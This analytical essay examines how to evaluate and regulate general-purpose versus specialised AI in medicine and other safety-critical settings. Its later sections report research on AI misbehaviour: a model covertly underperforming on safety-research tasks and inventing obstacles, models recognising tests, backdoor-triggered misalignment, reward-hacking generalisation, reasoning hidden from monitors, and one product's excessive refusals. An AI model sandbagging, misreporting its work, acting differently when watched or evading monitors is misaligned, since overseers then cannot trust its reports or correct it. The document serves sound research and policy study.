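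The researchers suspect that the general models' larger training data and faster development outweigh the benefit of specialising in medicine. An earlier version of the paper, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), adds that retrieval can make answers worse if the system finds the wrong material or uses it badly. The researchers could not test either explanation because they did not know how the clinical products work.

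### What the study compared

TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes that the makers of the clinical products have not published their base models, architectures or training methods. A specialised product could be an older general model with a medical search engine and added instructions. One peer reviewer pointed out that both clinical products answer questions from every branch of medicine, so they are broad too. The general models had search tools switched on during the tests. The study therefore compares five finished products that differ in age, budget and design as well as breadth.

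The tests were not equally fair to all five. OpenAI created HealthBench, and an OpenAI model came first on it. In the first version of the study, another OpenAI model did all the grading. After reviewers objected, the researchers switched to a panel of three general models from different companies and added the clinicians' ratings, which they now treat as their main evidence. OpenEvidence's HealthBench score fell from 74.3 to 62.6 between the two versions, although the researchers seem to have graded the same answers both times. The scores may therefore depend heavily on which models do the grading.

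OpenEvidence's answers to the public tests date from September 2025, five months before those of the general models. The general models' training data may also have included some of the public questions. Such overlap can't explain the result on the 100 real questions, which were unpublished. But clinicians had chosen to ask a general model those questions, and they might ask a literature search tool different ones.

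OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports this claim and the reply of the senior researcher, Eric Oermann, who stands by the study and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules require. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, since the researchers released only some of the questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who was not involved, thought the clinicians' ratings would favour general models because those models write more fluently. She also sees too little evidence that any of these systems improves patients' health.

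### Two studies with the opposite result

NOHARM is a test built from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) had specialists and other physicians rate 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A system can therefore lose marks for recommending something dangerous or for leaving out something important. In the first version, omissions made up about 77% of the severe errors.

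A specialised system narrowly led the first ranking. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* lists LiSA 1.0, from the medical publisher AMBOSS, at 62.3% and the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.9%. Gemini was best at avoiding harm, and LiSA's plans were the most complete.

The researchers revised the test in mid-2026. The main score is now an F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the system's recommendations the experts approved) with recall (how many of the appropriate actions it recommended):

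F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Four clinical products have now scored higher than four leading general models on a benchmark that counts a severe error 24 times as much as a mild one. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that LiSA, one of the clinical products, scored 86.15%, with a potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%. Doximity, which makes another of the clinical products, says that its own also ranked above the newer general models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

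Part of this lead may come from the products' built-in instructions. The general models performed best only when prompted for a complete plan, while the clinical products didn't need that prompt. Some companies also submitted systems after the researchers had published 30% of the cases. To see what cheating with these cases would look like, Wu and colleagues gave one model the cases and answers and trained another on them. Both did far better on the published cases than on the private ones, but none of the real products showed this gap.

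The other study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), appeared soon after the *Nature Medicine* paper. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialties. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. These scores show which answers physicians preferred, but not how often any system was wrong.

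OpenEvidence approached the study's lead researcher within days of the *Nature Medicine* paper, supplied the questions and paid the physicians, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*. About half the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those without one. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

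In both studies, the real questions came from users of the kind of system that won. NYU clinicians had put theirs to a GPT model, and Feng and colleagues drew theirs from OpenEvidence. An engineer would call this a difference in operational profile. It cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led on Feng's sample of HealthBench questions, though by less (+14.1 points on accuracy). OpenEvidence lost on HealthBench when general models graded answers against fixed criteria, and won when specialists picked the better of two answers. The model versions also differed between the two tests.

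All these rankings go out of date quickly. In September 2026, OpenEvidence reported that its new model Darwin had answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1% (TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*). The three scores are within six questions of each other, so MedQA can no longer separate the best systems. By the 3/*n* rule, Darwin's perfect score puts an upper bound of about 0.45% on its failure rate, and only for exam questions of this kind.

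### Chest X-rays

Imaging allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can give a broad model and a narrow network the same scans. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the lungs showed fluid. The narrow system was a set of simple classifiers, one for each finding. The others were vision-language models, which take an image and a written question.

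Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on patients with and without the finding, so a system that always says "yes" scores 50%. The researchers also replaced each X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, so a system that had answered correctly should change its answer.

| System | Type | Balanced accuracy | Correct answers that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on RAD-DINO features | Trained for each finding | 66.0% | 59.5% |
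| Gemma-4-26B | General | 63.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General | 61.0% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Medical | 57.4% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Medical | 50.0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | General | 48.9% | 15.0% |

The narrow system ranked first, but its lead over Gemma is within the margin of error, and it answered only 1,400 of the 1,976 questions in this comparison. It is also only partly narrow, because its classifiers use features from RAD-DINO, a network that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of X-rays. None of the systems was good enough to rely on. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

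LLaVA-Med, one of the medical models, answered "yes" to every question. In one group of questions, the finding was always present, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. A language model that was not given the X-rays scored 91.8% on the same group, higher than Gemma scored with them.

The gap was much wider in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025). A network trained on chest X-rays had a higher AUC than BiomedCLIP, a model trained on many kinds of biomedical images and text, for all 13 findings. The average AUCs were 0.80 and 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a collapsed lung, they were 0.88 and 0.58.

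*Does Bigger Mean Better?* (2025) reports a more favourable result for BiomedCLIP. At first, a small trained network beat it on both pneumonia and tuberculosis. The researchers then used some labelled scans to choose a better cut-off between "yes" and "no", after which BiomedCLIP overtook the network on pneumonia and nearly matched it on tuberculosis. A maker could easily do the same, but it would not have helped in the 13-finding comparison, because AUC does not depend on the cut-off.

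Specialised training seems to help most when a system has to choose from a fixed list. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* found that a small language model trained on one hospital's patient requests sorted them better than two models about 70 times its size that had no such training. In *PsychiatryBench*, Google's medical model MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at naming specific disorders. It scored 81.7% for writing management plans, while the best general models reached about 96% on open-ended tasks. Adam Rodman, one of the NOHARM researchers, divides his work similarly. He told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model.

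### When learning one task helps or harms another

Training a network on several tasks can help because the tasks overlap. A network that detects both fluid and an enlarged heart has to locate the lungs and heart for each, so training on scans labelled for one finding also helps it detect the other. But the best settings for the two tasks may differ, in which case the shared settings are a compromise.

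A very simple model shows when sharing pays. Suppose two tasks use the same weight, and the ideal values for the two tasks differ by *d*. A developer estimates the weight from *n* examples of each task, and the noise in each example has variance σ². Training on one task alone gives an expected squared error of σ²/*n*. Training on both gives

σ²/(2*n*) + *d*²/4.

The first term is half the error of training on one task alone, because there are twice as many examples. The second is the error added by compromising between the tasks. Sharing therefore helps when *d*² < 2σ²/*n*. With σ = 1 and *d* = 0.2, it helps if there are fewer than 50 examples of each task and hurts if there are more. A rare disease with few labelled scans is therefore more likely to benefit than a common one. A larger network could avoid the compromise by giving each task its own weight.

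Negative transfer occurs when a model trained on several tasks does worse at one of them than a model trained on that task alone. Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook measured a closely related effect in 2020, when they trained language models of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages. Accuracy on a test of language understanding fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. For languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Urdu, accuracy rose with the first few added languages and then fell. A somewhat larger model made up the loss at 30 languages, but not at 100.

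Medical findings may not compete in the same way. Aidoc's eleven-finding program did slightly better than its single-finding ones, though on different scans.

A model may also lose some general ability when it trains further on one subject. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* suggests this as one reason most medical models did no better than several general ones on questions about HIV. It also warns that the models differed in size and age, so the result does not show that medical training is useless. MedGemma allows a better test because the general model it was built from, Gemma 3, is public. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma did only slightly worse than Gemma 3 models of the same size on general tests, and beat much larger general models on medical images. The most expensive model in the comparison cost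 500 times as much to run as the smallest MedGemma.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a model is right for 77% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 97% of all other patients. Its average accuracy is 95%. A second model that is right for 93% of patients in every group has a lower average, but a regulator might reasonably prefer it.

Both narrow and general models have missed disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. In 2021 Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that networks trained on chest X-rays wrongly classified patients as healthy more often if they were Black, Hispanic, female or on low incomes. In 2025 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in vision-language models, which missed disease in marginalised groups more than radiologists did, especially in Black women. These studies don't show whether the gap is wider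 in general models, because neither was designed to compare narrow and general models on the same patients.

**Repeatability.** Even when frozen, language models often give different answers to the same input. One small language model in Lotfinia's study changed 0.7% of its answers when the researchers repeated the question. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large general model, set to pick the most probable word at every step, and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the server processed requests in batches of varying size, which changed the rounding in its arithmetic. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the rounding, all 1,000 answers were identical. This variation therefore comes from how a company runs a model, not from the model's breadth. A device maker that runs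 its own copy can remove it, but one that rents a model has to rely on the vendor to do so.

Patients and doctors rarely describe a case in the same words. NOHARM includes ten altered versions of each case, with changes that specialists judged irrelevant to the right advice. As Wu and colleagues tried more versions, the worst score fell less for the clinical products than for the general models. The specialised products were therefore more stable in this test, which is one of the few to measure stability directly for both types of system.

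**Inputs outside the intended use.** Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat. Gemma declined to answer 86% of the questions, usually on the grounds that the image showed no chest. The narrow classifiers, which can only output "yes" or "no", reported disease in 84% of cases. Breadth was an advantage here, because detecting the mistake requires some knowledge of what cats or chests look like. The maker of a narrow classifier could add a separate check that rejects anything other than a chest X-ray. Not all general models behaved as well as Gemma. Qwen answered questions about an image even when none was provided.

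A system can also refuse too often. UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the real questions in the *Nature Medicine* study, while the general models refused between 1% and 3%. Clinicians had asked all of these questions in their work, so many of the refusals probably withheld an answer that somebody needed.

The two versions of Vishwanath's study roughly show how scores change when vendors release new models. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the MedQA score fell from 96.2% to 94.2%, or ten questions out of 500. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose by 14 questions. The test settings may have differed, so the new models may not be the only cause. Specialised products change too. During the NOHARM tests, one company said it was updating its product and asked the researchers to retest it.

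A device maker would need to know which answers changed, as well as the change in the total. A new model that gets 10 fewer questions right could have made 10 new errors, or made 40 new errors and corrected 30 old ones. In the second case, the maker would have to investigate 40 new errors, any of which might affect the one function its product performs.

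## Which lessons carry over to systems without a fixed task specification?

The lesson that carries over best is that evidence about software applies only to the kind of use that produced it. The link between code size and faults and the rule that every part must trace to a requirement carry over poorly, because both assume that engineers can identify a part of the product and say what it should do. Engineers can still isolate a learned system from the rest of a product, but they can't cleanly separate the abilities inside it. They also have less reason to expect a system to behave in service as it did in tests, since some models can now distinguish tests from real use.

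### Does a larger model have more faults?

Engineers can estimate the number of faults in conventional software by multiplying its size by a fault density, but they can't do this for a trained network. The program that runs a language model is fairly short and repeats the same arithmetic, and nearly all of the model's size is in its weights. No requirement specifies the value of any one weight, so nobody can count the faulty ones. Adding weights can even reduce errors, as it did when Facebook's researchers enlarged their 30-language model.

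The old lesson still applies to the ordinary code around the model, which fetches documents, passes requests to other programs and filters answers. A model that can call 40 programs needs more of this code than one that can call two, and the extra code will probably bring more faults of the familiar kind.

Regulators are still tempted to rely on model size because it is easy to measure. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a model with no set purpose gives regulators little to base rules on except technical properties, such as its size and the computing power behind it. They consider these poor proxies for harm. For example, a small model that recommends insulin doses can do more harm than a large one that writes children's stories.

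### Can engineers remove the abilities a product does not need?

An airline that did not buy a weather radar can fly with the radar's driver switched off, because the driver is a separate section of code. A language model has no separate section for its knowledge of radar. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified picture in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Deleting neuron 1 to remove "cat" would also remove "chair". Sharing neurons lets a network represent more concepts, since 10,000 neurons make about 50 million pairs, but it means no concept has neurons of its own that an engineer could remove.

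Retraining can also change behavior that nobody meant to change. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied insecure code without disclosing the flaws. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight questions selected for the paper, about 20% of its answers were hostile to people or encouraged harm, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the retrained model advised a bored user to take random expired medicines.

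The researchers repeated the experiment with other models and other training sets. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the user had asked for it for educational purposes. An engineer who inspected only the code in that last training set would have found the same security holes and might have predicted the same effect.

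In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. It then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when they contained the phrase and almost never otherwise. A test team that didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

Other groups have reproduced the effect. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were harmful. The effect appeared even in a language model with only half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity associated with the harmful answers, and largely reversed the change by training on a few hundred good examples.

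These experiments used deliberately bad training data, so they don't show that a careful maker who trains a model on correctly labelled scans will get hostile answers on other subjects. Changes also don't always spread so far. In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic trained a version of the company's model Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model then cheated on other tasks that involved grading but was no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere. It helped with harmful requests only when the researchers told it it would be graded and made the grader visible.

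How widely a change spreads therefore depends on details that researchers are still working out. Until they can predict the spread, a maker who retrains a shared model for one task has to retest it on the others. The Anthropic result also creates a problem for certifiers, because an approval test is itself a graded task, and a model like this one might do things in the test that it would never do with patients.

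Isolation works better at the model's boundary. A language model can act only through the outputs and tools that engineers connect to it, so its connections may be easier to list than those of an operating system that shares memory and hardware with everything else. Aidoc's CARE, with its fixed list of outputs, is an example. But when the output is free text for a person to read, a conventional filter can only check its length and look for forbidden words. It can't tell whether the advice is right.

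### Can anyone trace a model's parts to their purpose?

Under DO-178C, an engineer should be able to pick any piece of code and find out why it is there. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, once hoped to explain models almost as completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's team long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. According to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

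The available explanations can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations for networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got results that seemed to show it responding to the people's emotions. The researchers had run a great many statistical comparisons without correcting for the number. A certifier could easily check an interpretability method by trying it on a random network. If the method explains that network as convincingly as the trained one, its explanation of the trained one provides little evidence of how the trained network works.

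The AI company Goodfire is more optimistic. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises the company's finding that most neurons have one identifiable role. Pruning the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. However, testingthewaters cautions that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs. The result also doesn't show which neurons a product could do without, since a neuron barely active on one input may matter for the next.

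Even a complete account of how a model works would supply only half of what DO-178C requires. Interpretability is a form of reverse engineering, so it shows what a model does, including its mistakes, but not what it should do. For example, if researchers found a group of neurons that lowers the estimated risk of a heart attack when the patient is a woman, they would still have to decide from medical evidence whether the model should make that adjustment.

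Partial explanations are still useful for monitoring. To monitor models in service, Anthropic uses tools that translate their internal activity into text, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In avionics terms, this is closer to health monitoring than to traceability.

### Evidence still belongs to a pattern of use

The earlier calculation for functions A and B applies unchanged to language models, but their makers usually lack the operational profile it requires.

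According to Wang and colleagues, evaluators of task-specific AI know what to measure, can cover the range of inputs, and can run tests that other teams can reproduce. These advantages weaken when a system has no fixed task. Evaluators then test general abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, but Wang and colleagues think the link between those scores and real work is often quite tenuous.

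A maker can at least estimate how much of the profile is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, says that the chance that the next input is of a type never seen before is roughly

(number of types seen exactly once) ÷ (number of inputs seen).

Suppose a maker logs 10,000 questions from patients and sorts them by type, and 800 types appear only once. About 8% of future questions will then be of types not in the log. Even 300 tests for every known type would give the maker no evidence about that 8%. The figure is a warning rather than a measurement of risk, because it depends on how finely the maker divides the types.

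Testing a random sample of real questions avoids the problem, because rare types appear in the sample as often as they do in use. But the maker can collect such a sample only after people have started using the product, and their use may change. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, point out that each new application of a general model requires only writing a prompt. Under DO-178C, an avionics supplier must write requirements and tests for each new function, so the profile rarely changes without somebody noticing. A nurse who finds that a discharge-letter program also answers questions about drug interactions can change its profile within a minute by using it for that.

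Somebody also has to decide whether each answer was correct. The 3/*n* rule assumes that every test ends in a clear pass or fail, which is reasonable for a dose but less so for a summary of a patient's history. A summary can mislead by leaving out an allergy, even if every sentence in it is true. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which AI-written code that passed its automatic tests was often still unfit for use. If graders disagree about 5% of answers, no number of tests will support a claim that the product fails less than 1% of the time.

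### Does a system behave in service as it did in tests?

Every calculation of failure rates from tests assumes that the software treats a test input like the same input in service. Conventional software can break this assumption, but normally only if someone programs it to. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them. An investigator can find such a mechanism in the code and ask who put it there. Some language models now respond to signs of how people will use the models' output, although nobody wrote code to make them do so.

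OpenAI's researchers measured one such effect in November 2026, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from IT之家. Staff had noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on AI safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. The researchers prepared pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the variable and function names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on improving AI capabilities. They scored the results against a hidden list of items. The model completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

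The researchers then removed some of the runs to see what accounted for the gap:

| Runs included | Gap in completion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated an intention to help less and hide it | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the shortfall was therefore associated with ethical doubt in the model's written reasoning, even when that reasoning never stated a decision to do less. This doesn't prove that the doubt caused the shortfall, because the runs with doubts may have differed in other ways. OpenAI found no evidence of a deliberate strategy. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI researcher's simpler explanation, that the model finds such tasks suspect but avoids refusing openly. Telling the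 model to be careful widened the gap by half, so adding that instruction to make a product safer could have the opposite effect.

Changing names and comments altered the result, so a certifier's test plan for a language model should vary them. Renaming a variable in conventional software has no effect on the compiled program's answers, which is why existing test plans leave this out.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied whether models notice that they are being tested. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These evaluations check whether a model acts as its developers intend, for example by staying within its permissions. Anthropic saw the same tendency and says it makes behaviour in real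 use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 2% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the measured rate is

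0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2% ≈ 0.18%.

If it has the same suspicion in only 10% of real cases, the rate in service is

0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 2% ≈ 1.8%,

or ten times as high. This is the calculation for functions A and B again, with suspicion in place of the choice of function. If the two rule-breaking rates were equal, the suspicion would make no difference.

Nobody has published good estimates of those two rates for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse.

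Systems can also behave better in production than in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about what a test is measuring respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. The tests were therefore useful for choosing between models but unreliable for estimating the failure rate, which a certifier needs.

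Neither the framing experiment nor AISI's result is direct evidence about medical or flight tasks. OpenAI's tasks were all computer code for AI research, and the doubts concerned that research. AISI studied whether models do things they shouldn't, rather than how accurately they perform tasks such as reading X-rays. The hypothetical runway network only turns images into two numbers, so it cannot reason about tests. A conversational medical product can, and some clinical requests, such as a high dose of morphine for a dying patient, might well raise ethical doubts in its reasoning. To find out, its maker could copy OpenAI's design by writing each case both as an exam question and as a message from a ward, with identical clinical facts, and comparing the answers.

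Monitoring the system in service has become harder. Monitors usually read a model's written reasoning along with its actions, but Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind AISI's article, finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

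### Approving only bounded applications

Safety engineers and regulators disagree about how to handle general-purpose systems, for which many of the usual premises fail. The most conservative answer is to approve only particular applications, never the model itself. Wang and colleagues recommend that rules target uses and their effects, and consider everything that could prevent harm in a given use, including people and procedures. A hospital might use the same model for appointment letters and chemotherapy doses, but a single set of rules for the model would have to ignore the details that make the second use dangerous.

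Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear and AI systems, argued in 2023 that developers should define an operational design domain for AI systems before anyone assesses their risks. The University of York's 2021 method for machine-learning components similarly starts from the safety requirements of a system in a described environment. This approach fits how the FAA already treats operating systems and how the FDA treats phones.

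*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build such an application. It argues that a system needs more formal constraints as it gains freedom to act, and it doesn't count a prompt as a constraint, because nothing forces the model to obey it. As in run-time assurance, separate software rejects any proposed action that breaks a hard limit and switches to a fallback if conditions change. For example, if a model allocates patients to 20 intensive care beds, a few lines of code can reject any plan that uses 21, but they can't check whether the beds went to the patients who needed them most. The paper is conceptual and reports no trials of the design in a hospital or an aircraft.

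Relins and Birks think that limiting a general model's application may achieve less than it seems to. They believe every product built on a general model inherits its open-ended outputs, learned biases and fluent but unreliable explanations, and that a tailored interface can make the product look narrower than it is. Betley's experiment gives some support to the idea that a model can have unwanted tendencies outside the task at hand.

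The form of the output seems to matter more here than the breadth of the model. CARE's maker could measure how often each flag was right without knowing what else the foundation model could do, and any odd tendencies that affected the flags on the test scans would have lowered the scores. A program that drafts a whole radiology report can go wrong in far more ways that the test did not score. An applicant seeking approval for a bounded application should therefore have to show that its outputs are bounded, not just state a narrow intended use.

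### Examining a system like a doctor

Limiting a general model's outputs sacrifices much of what people want from it, such as answers to questions nobody anticipated. The FDA's competency proposal would allow such answers on roughly the terms that society applies to doctors, who also work without a fixed list of tasks. Its supporters can argue that a product that handles unexpected questions well might be safer than one that is certified for eleven conditions and provides no information about a twelfth.

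Doctors' exam scores give some indication of how their patients will fare. In 2014 John Norcini and colleagues compared the licensing exam scores of about 2,500 foreign-trained doctors with the outcomes of roughly 61,000 hospital stays for heart attacks and heart failure. Each additional point on the clinical knowledge exam was associated with about 0.2% fewer deaths. No one seems to have done a comparable study linking AI products' test scores to later patient outcomes.

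The exam works partly because examiners can assume so much about candidates. Every candidate has human eyesight and common sense, has spent years with patients, and learned the subject in roughly the same order. A candidate who can interpret a difficult X-ray can certainly recognize a chest, so no board tests for that. These assumptions can fail for models. One model in Lotfinia's study scored highly on X-ray questions without seeing the X-rays. A human candidate with that score would almost certainly have looked at the images, and the examiner would be right to infer some skill at reading them.

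Doctors also make their mistakes separately. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors has a 1% chance of never having learned about a dangerous drug interaction. About ten will have the gap, and their patients can get a second opinion from one of the other 990. If all 1,000 practices instead rely on one model with the same 1% chance of the gap, there is a 99% chance that no patient is affected and a 1% chance that every patient is. The average harm is the same, but if the model has the gap, a second opinion from it will repeat the mistake.

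Doctors know when they are being examined and may be more careful then. Licensing boards can cope with this because the exam mainly tests knowledge, while colleagues observe the doctor's conduct over years of ordinary work. But a vendor may replace a model after a few months, before anyone has observed it for long, and the new version may behave differently in ways that a doctor would not after a short absence.

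In some respects a model is easier to examine than a person. A model can be tested on 10,000 cases, retested the next day with the wording changed, and given the whole set again a month later, which no doctor could do. If the vendor freezes the model, evidence from one copy also applies to the others. These advantages suggest that a competency test for models should use far more cases than a medical exam, including many that a medical board would consider too easy, and should check directly whether success on some cases predicts success on others.

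### Regulating general-purpose systems separately

Relins and Birks want official guidance to treat general-purpose AI as its own category. They argue that police forces apply safeguards that researchers developed for narrow systems, which required somebody to define the task, label examples and measure errors in order to build them. With a general model, a force can skip all of that work and still have something that appears to function. Relins and Birks would prefer forces to use the simplest technology that does the job, and want police to pause operational use until an independent national body has gathered enough evidence.

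Separate treatment could also change when approval happens. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that pre-release tests should no longer be the main means of control. It notes that one Anthropic model's most worrying behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use, and it recommends staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, paused access, and wrote new tests based on those failures.

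The EU's AI Act already places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues object that rules for such models tend to be broad but shallow, since they can't take into account how anyone will use the model. This is a good argument against a rule classifying models as safe or unsafe, but it is less persuasive against a duty to supply information, because no rule about a device can make the model's developer disclose its training data or planned updates. Suppliers of shared aircraft computers already have to state a usage domain. A similar duty for model developers would give device makers information to work from and leave the medical judgement with the FDA.

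### If current methods cannot cover them

Some engineers think nobody can currently assure a general-purpose system for a dangerous function. Dai and colleagues quote the engineer Missy Cummings, who wrote that "GenAI is simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". Relins and Birks say a field that can't establish whether outputs are fit for use can't certify them as safe. They cite a 2024 statement by the UK's AI safety institute that evaluations could not provide confident assurance of safety.

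Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the argument in more detail in 2024. Classical assurance requires an almost complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned part as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems, some of them conventional and highly assured. They accept that this is difficult when the guard itself needs machine learning, for example to recognise a pedestrian. In that case they recommend measures such as using several different systems or dividing the operating conditions into small domains that engineers can examine one at a time.

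This position is hard to dispute for the strictest levels. Testing alone can't show that a system meets them, and no one can reasonably claim before testing that a language model is 99% likely to be fault-free, because a general model lacks most of the requirements, reviews and traceability that might justify such confidence.

The position is weaker where failures are measurable and less harmful. A program that misses 5% of kidney stones may be worth having if it never delays the normal reading of a scan, and 280 scans are enough to roughly estimate how well it works. Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at York proposed in 2025 that both narrow and general AI should have a safety argument that covers the whole system in its setting, with evidence in proportion to the risk. By that standard, a general model might pass easily in a harmless role but have no acceptable argument for controlling a ventilator.

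If regulators refuse every conversational product that can't meet the standards for conventional software, some patients will go without such a product's advice about their insulin, and others will ask ordinary chatbots that no regulator has examined.
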